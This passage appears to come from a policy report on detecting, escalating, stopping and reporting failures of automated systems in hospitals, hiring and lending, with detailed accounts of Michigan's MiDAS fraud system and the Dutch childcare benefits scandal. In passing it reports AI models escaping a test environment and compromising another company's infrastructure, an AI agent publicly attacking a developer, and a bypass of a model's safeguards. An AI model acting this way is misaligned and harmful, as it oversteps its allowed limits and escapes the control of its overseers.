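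The time staff spend on each case can also indicate whether they reviewed it. Potter describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleging that its doctors could deny claims in batches, at about one per second. At that speed, a doctor's signature would not be evidence that anyone had reviewed the claim.

### How notices and reasons expose a failure

To complain about a wrong decision, people have to know about it and have some idea why it was made. US lenders must normally tell applicants about a refusal within 30 days and give the specific main reasons, or explain how to get them. Under the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

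These adverse-action notices expose some faults better than others. An applicant whose credit file contained one of Equifax's duplicated debts could have found it by reading the file. An applicant with a wrong Equifax score might have found nothing, because the error was in the calculation and the file could be correct. Someone who accepts a loan at a high interest rate is usually not entitled to reasons, so the women who overpaid on the online lending platform had little to alert them. A notice is also useless if the reason it gives is false, as some of Earnest's were.

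#### The EU Court's rulings

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Where these decisions are allowed, the person usually has the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether these rules cover a credit score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

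The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender does not know how the score works and the agency does not have to explain it. The ruling gives operators another reason to examine their override rates, since a lender will find it hard to argue that its staff make the decisions if they nearly always follow the score. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who follows a CV score, although the Court has not ruled on that.

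In February 2025 the Court decided how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the assessment had used her personal data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome could be. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

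This kind of explanation can help people find errors, such as work experience that the software missed. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer for many high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit scoring. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Complaints are more useful to operators who look for patterns in them. Suppose a CV tool ignores jobs listed in a side column and wrongly rejects 300 of 10,000 applicants. If the rejection email gives no reason, those 300 people have no more apparent cause to complain than other rejected applicants. If it says that the software found no relevant experience, and one in 20 of them objects, the employer will receive 15 complaints about the same fault. If the employer corrects only those 15 applications, the other 285 people will remain wrongly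 rejected.

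## What should happen when a warning appears?

A warning prevents harm only if someone who can restrict or stop the system acts on it in time. Public agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands kept harming people long after the first clear warnings. Neither agency is a hospital, employer or lender, but courts and investigators have reconstructed both cases in unusual detail.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

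In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers' reports. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The software recorded fraud against anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, and against anyone who ticked certain answers, even if they had said a mistake was unintentional. People in either group then owed the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the agency could take from their wages and tax refunds.

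MiDAS applied fixed "logic trees" that the agency had written and a software company had coded. It did not learn from data. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

Before the software's launch, a consultant advised Michigan's unemployment agency to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended. The agency automated the decisions anyway. The number of people suspected of fraud then grew fivefold, and income from penalties raised one of the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that the agency presented these figures as a success, because it had bought the software partly to stop improper payments. Lawyers noticed a surge in appeals, many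 of them successful, and the agency also disregarded internal warnings. A legal advocacy group sued in April 2015, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015). The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August, after 22 months. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* quotes the vendor as saying that this happened only once the problem had become a big enough issue in the papers.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 wrong findings in total. Staff could apply the same logic trees as the software, which helps explain why involving them did not prevent more of the errors.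 The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 cases the software had decided alone (Associated Press, 2017).

Most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid, but they had not intended fraud, and the software had no means of determining intent. Other errors came from averaging wages. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. By May 2017, about halfway through its review of cases with staff involvement, the agency had found this kind of averaging in 72% of its reversals, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

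The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, but some people had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a further $20 million settlement, for about 3,000 people, came only in January 2024. Kohl adds that the agency had sent many findings to old addresses and was still collecting money from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

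### The Dutch childcare benefits memo

The Dutch tax administration's benefits department pays parents part of their childcare costs. For years it stopped payments to parents it suspected of fraud and demanded money back, often without good evidence. In a case known as CAF-11, it suspected a childminding agency of fraud and acted against the parents who used it. In March 2017, an internal memo advised the department to compensate those parents. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traces what happened to that advice.

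| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The Council of State, the highest general administrative court, rules for a parent in the case |
| 10 March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, the department's legal coordinator, writes the memo |
| 14 March 2017 | Managers discuss it at an away day and set up two working groups |
| June 2017 | The parents' lawyer suspends talks, after disputes over compensation and the documents the department demands |
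| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman publishes a report on the case |
| Autumn 2018 | Auditors search for documents by file and folder name and do not find the memo |
| June 2019 | An internal review finds the original fraud investigation unsound. The responsible minister asks whether anyone had raised doubts earlier, and Palmen sends the memo again |
| August 2020 | Palmen submits it for a parliamentary inquiry, but a ministry official does not pass it on |
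| October 2020 | The ministry releases it after members of parliament find a reference to it and ask for it |

Managers read the memo and responded to it, so poor communication only partly explains the failure. One working group took until June 2018 to produce new process charts. The other met twice before the talks with the lawyer and kept no minutes. The memo had no date, author or addressee, and nobody sent it to the secretary who archived the management team's papers.

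The ministry at first withheld the memo from the parliamentary inquiry because it had not been escalated to the most senior officials. Officials told PwC that by 2019 the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report had already made its content known. That may explain why they paid the memo little attention then, but it also means the department had received much the same warning from three sources by August 2017.

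The tax administration used a machine-learning model to select benefit applications for manual checks, and the Dutch data protection authority criticised its use of nationality in 2020. But the CAF-11 case began with health inspectors' reports about the childminding agency, and PwC's timeline describes failures by people. It is unclear how much of the wider scandal the model caused.

Palmen is now the minister in charge of compensation. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of the compensation schemes settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675 to meet its target for the end of 2027. In November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and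 Mathlouti, 2026).

### An escalation process

An operator can guard against such failures by agreeing on a process before it launches a system.

1. Set the threshold in advance, and set it in both directions. Once people have seen a result, they can usually find a reason to accept it, especially if it looks like success. A limit on unexpected increases would have made Michigan investigate the fivefold rise.
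2. Name one owner and a deputy. By October 2020, 24 Dutch officials had received the memo by email. When a warning goes to many people, each can assume that someone else will deal with it.
3. Set a time limit. If the owner has not made a decision by then, the warning goes automatically to a more senior manager.
4. Give the failure a provisional severity grade, based on the worst harm that is plausible. The grade determines how quickly the owner must act, and the owner can lower it when better evidence arrives.
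5. Give the owner authority to restrict or stop the system. The owner should not need permission from a manager whose budget or targets depend on it.
6. Test the fallback before anyone needs it. An operator that has cut the staff who used to do the work may find that it can't switch the system off.
7. Preserve the evidence, including inputs, outputs, settings and software versions, and suspend any routine deletion. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend keeping organisational records too, such as approvals and escalation routes, because the cause may be a decision and not a technical fault.
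8. Search for people already affected. Many of them don't know about the error, and those who do may have missed the deadline to appeal.
9. Correct the fault and its consequences. Fixing the software protects the next applicant but does nothing for the last one.
10. Write the conditions for restarting before the repair arrives. Otherwise, pressure to resume can decide what counts as good enough.

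The process should accept warnings from staff and the public as well as from automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

#### Who can stop the system?

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped it, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. The incidents are not a representative sample of AI failures, but the distinction is useful because an employer may be able to switch off a CV tool without having authorised anyone to do so.

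People who are allowed to stop a system don't always do so. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone could have. The man later died. Operators should therefore make stopping the system a specific person's job and practise it.

Operators should also be able to stop part of a system. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, a hospital that can switch off an alert only for the whole building has to switch it off in every ward to stop a fault in one.

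#### What does stopping cost?

Stopping a faulty system can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose a sepsis alert's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 66%, and nurses screening patients by hand would catch 55% of cases in time. If the hospital switches the alert off, staff will miss 11 more of every 100 patients with sepsis. The hospital would do better to keep the alert on, tell staff it has become less reliable, and add manual screening on the wards where it fails most often.

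In other cases, stopping causes few problems. If Michigan had held back fraud penalties until someone had checked them properly, the main drawback would have been a delay in collecting any money the state was owed. Closing the whole benefits service would have been much worse. When the agency did that for a week in November 2026 to change its software, it warned that some claimants might get their money late, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). An operator should therefore look for the smallest restriction that prevents the harm. It can often keep the system running but block its most damaging action, such as an automatic rejection.

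The fallback also needs enough capacity. Michigan's agency had planned to use MiDAS to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. An operator can test its fallback by running one department without the system for a day and measuring the delays and errors.

#### When can it restart?

Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained what to preserve or when operation may resume. Operators have to write most of these rules themselves.

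Before restarting a system, operators need evidence that the repair works, and they can restart it in stages. Anthropic trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the government's order, then gradually restored access to its models. A hospital could similarly run a repaired alert silently, then use it on one ward before returning it to all of them.

### A worked case: a CV tool after an update

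Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a week, 600 from people under 40 and 400 from people aged 40 or over. Its CV tool normally advances 20% of the younger applicants and 19% of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.95. The employer checks the figures every Monday and requires a decision within one day if the ratio is below 0.80 and *z* is above 1.96.

| Day | Evidence available | Decision |
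|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The vendor installs an update without telling the employer | None |
| 7 | The tool advanced 126 of 600 younger applicants (21%) and 52 of 400 older ones (13%). The ratio is 0.62 and *z* is 3.2 | The owner opens a case and gives it the highest provisional severity, because the tool may be excluding people by age |
| 8 | The log shows a new software version since day 0. The gap appears within most vacancies. Of 200 stored test CVs, 31 get a different result, compared with the usual 4 | The owner stops automatic rejections, has recruiters read every application, suspends deletion and saves the records |
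| 9 | In 300 paired tests that change only the dates on a CV, 294 pairs get the same result and 3 favour each version | The case stays open, because the paired tests do not explain the gap |
| 10 | Staff compare the 31 test CVs with the data the tool extracted. In 26, everything after page two is missing | The employer reports the fault to the vendor and starts rereading rejected CVs of more than two pages |
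| 14 | The vendor confirms that its new document reader cuts off long CVs | The employer sets its conditions for restarting |
| 17 | Recruiters have reread 210 rejected CVs and found 34 qualified applicants, 28 of them aged 40 or over | The employer interviews 29. It tells the other five that the job has gone and offers them an interview for the next similar one |
| 21 | With the corrected version, 5 of the 200 test CVs differ from their results before the update, and the tool reads 40 long CVs in full | The tool runs silently for two weeks while recruiters make the decisions |
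| 35 | In the silent run, the tool would have advanced 240 of 1,200 younger applicants and 150 of 800 older ones, a ratio of 0.94 | The employer restarts the tool the next day and checks it daily for four weeks |
| 64 | The daily checks have found no new fault | The owner closes the case |

On day 8 the owner had enough evidence to act, even without knowing the cause or whether the gap amounted to unlawful discrimination, because the burden of the restriction was small compared with the possible harm. Recruiters had to read about 820 more applications a week, which takes 55 hours at four minutes each. If the owner had waited another week for proof, about 24 older applicants would have lost their chance of an interview. The law may also require the employer to suspend the tool or notify others.

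Recruiters can be biased too, so the employer should calculate the impact ratio of the decisions they make while standing in for the tool. If the ratio is 0.70, the fallback is also failing.

The paired tests correctly showed that the tool did not react to dates, but they could easily have misled the employer because the fault depended on CV length, and older applicants tended to have longer CVs. If the employer had treated the tests as proof of fairness, it would have closed the case on day 9.

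The cause also determined which applicants to look for. A search limited to older applicants would have missed six qualified younger people with long CVs. Rereading every rejected application would also have found them, but would have taken much longer.

An employer with a tenth of the applications would typically have needed about four weeks of data to reach the same threshold, so the stored test CVs are the better safeguard for a small employer. The larger employer could have avoided the failure if its contract had required notice of updates, because it could then have rerun the test CVs before using the new version. It should add that requirement before closing the case, and include some long CVs in its test set.

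### Harm that no single case reveals

Each rejection in the example would have looked ordinary on its own. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem in the rules that governments use. They proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident requires international coordination, which is what they mean by "escalate":

- whether AI contributed to the incident
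- whether the rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military
- whether it is dangerous enough to escalate before any harm occurs, such as help with a biological weapon
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- whether it has caused a recognised type of harm, and whether that harm is at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale
- whether containing it requires other countries
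- whether permanent damage in one country affects others
- whether it is a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere

They then worked through ten incidents to see how the criteria would have classified each.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; sexualised deepfakes made without consent; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; false information planted in chatbots' training data |
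| Alert other countries | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software developer |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; an AI company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

None of the ten incidents occurred in hospital care, recruitment or lending. The psychological harm is a health harm, but it arose from people's ordinary use of chatbots. The results therefore do not show how well hospitals, employers or lenders escalate their own failures. They also cannot provide a general rate of missed incidents, because they cover only ten incidents and the classifications depend on the researchers' judgement.

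The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as the cyber-espionage, but were harder to apply to harm that accumulated from many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so assessing each image separately would never have led to escalation. The deepfakes and the psychological harm met the criteria only because the researchers grouped incidents with a common cause.

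Neither group of incidents reached level 4 in any category of harm under the severity scale's numerical definitions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the criteria have no rule for combining ratings across categories. The decision to escalate therefore rested partly on a judgement that the total harm was severe. Another assessor could have rated the harm lower and only alerted other countries.

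Gomez and colleagues find similar gaps in existing law. California's law on advanced AI refers to "a single incident" and, for some harms, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance avoid part of this problem by requiring firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. An employer can combine complaints about a CV tool in the same way if the employer records the suspected cause and software version for each one.

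#### Tolerance limits for continuing harm

Some harm has no clear beginning or end, so it is hard to decide when to escalate. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that figure does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed. An authority that waited for a distinct incident might never escalate, but if it escalated whenever such users existed, it would be doing so constantly.

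Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance limits, which banks already use for fraud losses. Organisations would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and escalate when the rate, severity or distribution changed abnormally or crossed a fixed limit. The main obstacle is data, because AI companies hold most of the records and define the harms differently.

A hospital can apply the method to its own systems more easily. Suppose clinicians normally correct a wrong drug name in 2 of every 1,000 notes from an AI scribe. Each corrected error is minor, but the hospital escalates if the monthly rate exceeds 4 per 1,000. With 5,000 notes a month, it expects 10 errors and escalates if it reaches 21. If the underlying rate has not changed, the chance of that happening in a given month is about 0.2%.

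The hospital should base the limit on how much harm it is willing to accept, as well as on the usual error rate. If the scribe had been getting 20 drug names wrong per 1,000 notes since launch, a limit based only on the usual rate would not trigger a warning.

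## What must be reported to authorities, and does reporting work?

An operator that discovers a critical failure may also have to report it to an authority, or help the provider do so. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or later. Until then, European hospitals and banks report failures mainly under older rules for medical devices and finance, while employers have no equivalent rules. Studies of medical device reports suggest that these reports help explain failures somebody has already noticed, but seldom reveal hidden ones.

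### The operator's duties

Article 26 of the AI Act gives organisations that use high-risk systems four duties that matter here:

- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant findings to the provider
- keep the logs that the system generates, as far as the operator controls them, for at least six months
- suspend the system, and tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, if using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
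- tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authority

Six months of logs is too little for a lender that judges its model by defaults within a year. Banks have to keep their logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period. An employer should keep logs for at least as long as rejected applicants have to bring a claim.

The duty to suspend can arise before anyone is hurt, so it covers some failures that are not yet serious incidents. A hospital whose sepsis alert has dropped from 80% to 66% sensitivity might have to suspend it because of that drop alone. But switching off such an alert can leave more patients untreated than keeping it on, and Article 26 has no express exception for that case. The hospital should immediately send the authority the figures and the restrictions it proposes instead of suspension.

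For serious incidents, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the operator takes over the provider's reporting duties and would have to investigate a system whose inner workings it probably can't see. A contract that names an emergency contact at the provider makes this less likely.

### The provider's duties and deadlines

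Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, including data from operators, on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. The deadline depends on the type of incident, according to the text of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
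|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware of it |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

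The two-day limit for reporting widespread infringements could apply to recruitment. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, and a CV tool that rejects women in Germany, France and Spain seems to fit. The draft guidance makes this less certain, because its examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. Under the draft, the limit also applies only if the infringement is a serious incident.

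After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An operator should therefore be wary of a vendor that offers an immediate fix, and should save the logs and the old version's outputs before accepting it. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

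### Has the duty to report started?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

It moved the starting date for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The operator's duties under Article 26 also start on these later dates, because Article 26 is in Section 3.

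Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that dates the amendments do not address stay the same, and the general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus* treats both articles as applicable since then. It describes the date for AI in regulated products as brought forward. The original Act delayed the classification of those products "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, but the new wording no longer mentions corresponding obligations.

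Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, disagrees in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which give December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting too.

On the wording alone, Digital Policy Alert is right that Article 73's start date did not change. But two other provisions leave the article with almost nothing to apply to. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, and its start date did change. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly on or after those dates. This condition applies to every CV tool and credit model now on sale. In practice, Latvijas Banka's dates are therefore the ones to plan for, although no court has decided the question. A provider that learns of a death can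 still report it voluntarily.

Article 111 will still matter after 2027 because, according to the regulation's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the EU market. If a provider first sold a CV tool in early 2027 and never significantly changed its design, an employer could buy that tool in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to report its failures. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An operator should ask each provider when it first sold the model and when it last changed the design.

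The guidance is not final either. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but only a draft appeared that September, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft after the 2026 amendments. The 24-hour limit is therefore a proposal. Parts of the draft are also unfinished. For example, it has only an ellipsis in brackets where it should give an example of a rights incident involving a medical device. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish separate guidance, with a template, on providers' monitoring plans.

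### How sector rules divide the work

Where another EU law already requires incident reports, the AI Act usually adds only a report on infringements of fundamental rights.

**Medical devices.** Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the device authority within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. These rules already apply, and they are broader than the AI Act in one respect because they include incidents that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. If a sepsis alert system is a medical device, its failure to flag a case can therefore be reportable even if a nurse caught the case in time. The regulation leaves it to member states to encourage hospitals to report, and some, including Germany, require it.

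**Finance.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The first notification is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. DORA covers the security of computer systems and its effect on data and services, so it would not normally apply to a credit model that discriminates but works without technical faults. The AI Act's rights report is meant to cover such cases. One example in the draft guidance is a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

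This exemption depends on who provides the system, not who uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider with DORA duties, so under the AI Act it would report only rights infringements. If the bank bought the model from a software company with no equivalent duties under other laws, that company would have to report every kind of serious incident.

**Recruitment.** Employers have no recruitment-specific system for reporting a faulty hiring tool. Data protection law requires them to report a personal data breach, such as leaked CVs, but an unfair rejection does not count as one.

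The table applies these rules to some typical failures, assuming that the AI Act's duties have started.

| Failure | Report under sector rules | Report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A sepsis alert that is a medical device misses a patient, who dies | Yes | No, unless it also infringes fundamental rights |
| A CV tool excludes women across thousands of applications | No | Yes |
| A bank's own credit model is offline for two days | Yes, if the incident is major under DORA | No |
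| The same model rejects people from minority neighbourhoods | Probably not | Yes |
| The same model gives wrong scores to people of every group | Only if it counts as a major computer incident | Probably not |

The last row is the least satisfactory. An error like Equifax's can affect hundreds of thousands of people and still be covered by neither regime, because it takes no system offline and singles out no group.

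Providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority when they, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model on which their high-risk system is built. Medical devices and systems provided by financial institutions are among the exceptions. An employer using a recruitment tool covered by this rule would remain under national supervision, so the employer and the provider could deal with different regulators about the same failure.

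### Reporting in the United States

US hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death. They must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they don't have to.

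The reporting duty covers only medical devices, and US law doesn't count some software that supports doctors' decisions as a device. Epic's first sepsis model had no FDA clearance, so the cases it missed were unlikely to reach the FDA as device reports.

Banks have no comparable duty to report model failures. US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. They still expect banks to validate models and monitor their results, but the new guidance excludes generative AI and has no instruction to report a model that fails. A separate rule requires banks to notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours. Like DORA, that rule is designed for disruptions and would rarely apply to a biased credit score.

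State laws have moved away from reporting. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required operators to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had discriminated. In May 2026, before that requirement took effect, the state replaced the law with a narrower one that omits it and starts in January 2027. Illinois and New York City require employers to tell applicants about certain AI tools, but not to report failures. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, but this data helps an investigator only after somebody has complained. California's law on advanced AI requires incident reports, but only from the companies that develop the largest models.

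From December 2027, European employers will therefore have a duty that most US employers do not. Hospitals in both Europe and the US work under established device rules.

### What device reports reveal

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE, which researchers can use to test whether reporting works. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of the events involved a problem with how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. These findings are useful to hospitals because they control how the devices are used and much of the data that goes into them.

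Other reports contain too little information to be of much help. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share potentially related to the AI could therefore be from 25% to 60%.

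Many failures are never reported. Lin and colleagues found reports for only 36 of 691 AI-enabled devices, and it is hard to believe that none of the other 655 ever malfunctioned. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared records of harm to Medicare patients with hospitals' own incident reports, and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events, often because they had not recognised them as something to report. Most of these events were injuries that staff could see, so missed alerts probably go unreported even more often.

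Reports can also be late. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports to the FDA on devices of all kinds. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days, and 9% took more than 180 days. A fixed deadline evidently works most of the time, but the 30 days start only once the company knows about the event.

The failures described earlier fit this pattern. Academics, a rejected applicant and lawyers handling appeals uncovered several of them, and none of those first came to light through a mandatory incident report.

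Reporting is more useful for connecting cases. Suppose a fault harms one patient a year in each of 200 hospitals. Each hospital sees one odd event, but an authority that receives reports of even a quarter of them has 50 similar cases. The TruDi reports were partly useful in this way, because they allowed Reuters to notice a possible pattern.

### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

The FDA warns that MAUDE reports cannot show how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many events go unreported or how often hospitals use each device. For example, if one product has 40 reports from 4 million scans and another has 10 reports from 200,000, the second has the higher reported rate (1 in 20,000 scans, compared with 1 in 100,000) despite having fewer reports. If hospitals reported half of the first product's failures and a tenth of the second's, the second would actually fail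 25 times as often per scan.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. According to Stanford's AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If the use of AI doubled over that time, incidents per use fell by about 22%. More press attention could also have raised the count, because the database relies largely on news stories. It therefore over-represents failures that make good stories, such as a chatbot behaving strangely, and is likely to miss a credit model that slightly overcharges women.

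Turning such counts into rates requires figures on how much the systems are used. Providers are best placed to supply these figures, since they often know how many cases their systems process. But Article 73 does not require providers to include them in a report, or authorities to publish the reports they receive. Unless that changes, outside researchers will not be able to study European AI reports as they have studied MAUDE.

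### The case for reporting near misses

Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault sooner. Suppose a faulty alert fails to flag ten patients a week across all the hospitals that use it. Staff notice most of these failures in time, but one in 100 leads to a death. An authority that receives only reports of deaths will wait ten weeks on average for the first, while one that also receives reports of near misses could have ten reports after the first week.

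Including near misses would also reduce the pressure to settle causation before reporting. Article 73 requires a report only if harm has happened and the AI system at least plausibly caused it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) discusses a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The paper concludes that this incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. The case concerned the separate rules for general-purpose models, but operators face the same difficulty when a dangerous failure happens to cause no harm.

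Companies object to the burden. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk rules. According to the regulation itself, late technical standards had made compliance harder than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the delay has only provided more time. However, much of the work of a good report is preserving evidence and finding the people affected, which an operator should do anyway. The extra work comes mainly from overlapping forms and deadlines, and the Commission has yet to explain how several of the regimes fit together.

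Liability is a harder problem, because a report can give claimants the company's own description of the fault. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, for general-purpose models, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps with regulators, but claimants can still rely on the facts in the report.

Aviation keeps learning from mistakes separate from punishing them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in US aviation and removed their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. US hospitals have a partial equivalent, because a 2005 law keeps most reports to patient safety organisations out of court. Employers and lenders have nothing similar. Confidentiality would be harder to justify there, because rejected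 applicants may need the report to find out that they have a claim.

The strongest objection to reporting every near miss is that an authority could easily overlook the few reports that matter. If a hospital's alert misses ten patients a month, in line with its documented miss rate, the hospital would file 120 reports a year. A thousand such hospitals would file 120,000, nearly all describing normal performance.

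Quarterly summaries would solve most of this problem. Each hospital could report how many patients the alert assessed, how many cases it missed and how many of those patients came to harm. That would reduce 120,000 reports to 4,000 and supply the missing figures on use. Deaths, and discrimination by a CV tool or credit model, would still need individual reports within days.

The summaries should also be public. For years the FDA let some manufacturers file summary reports that did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that these reports had covered at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. Surgeons who checked MAUDE before choosing a device had seen only a fraction of the device's problems. The FDA ended the programme and released the data that year.
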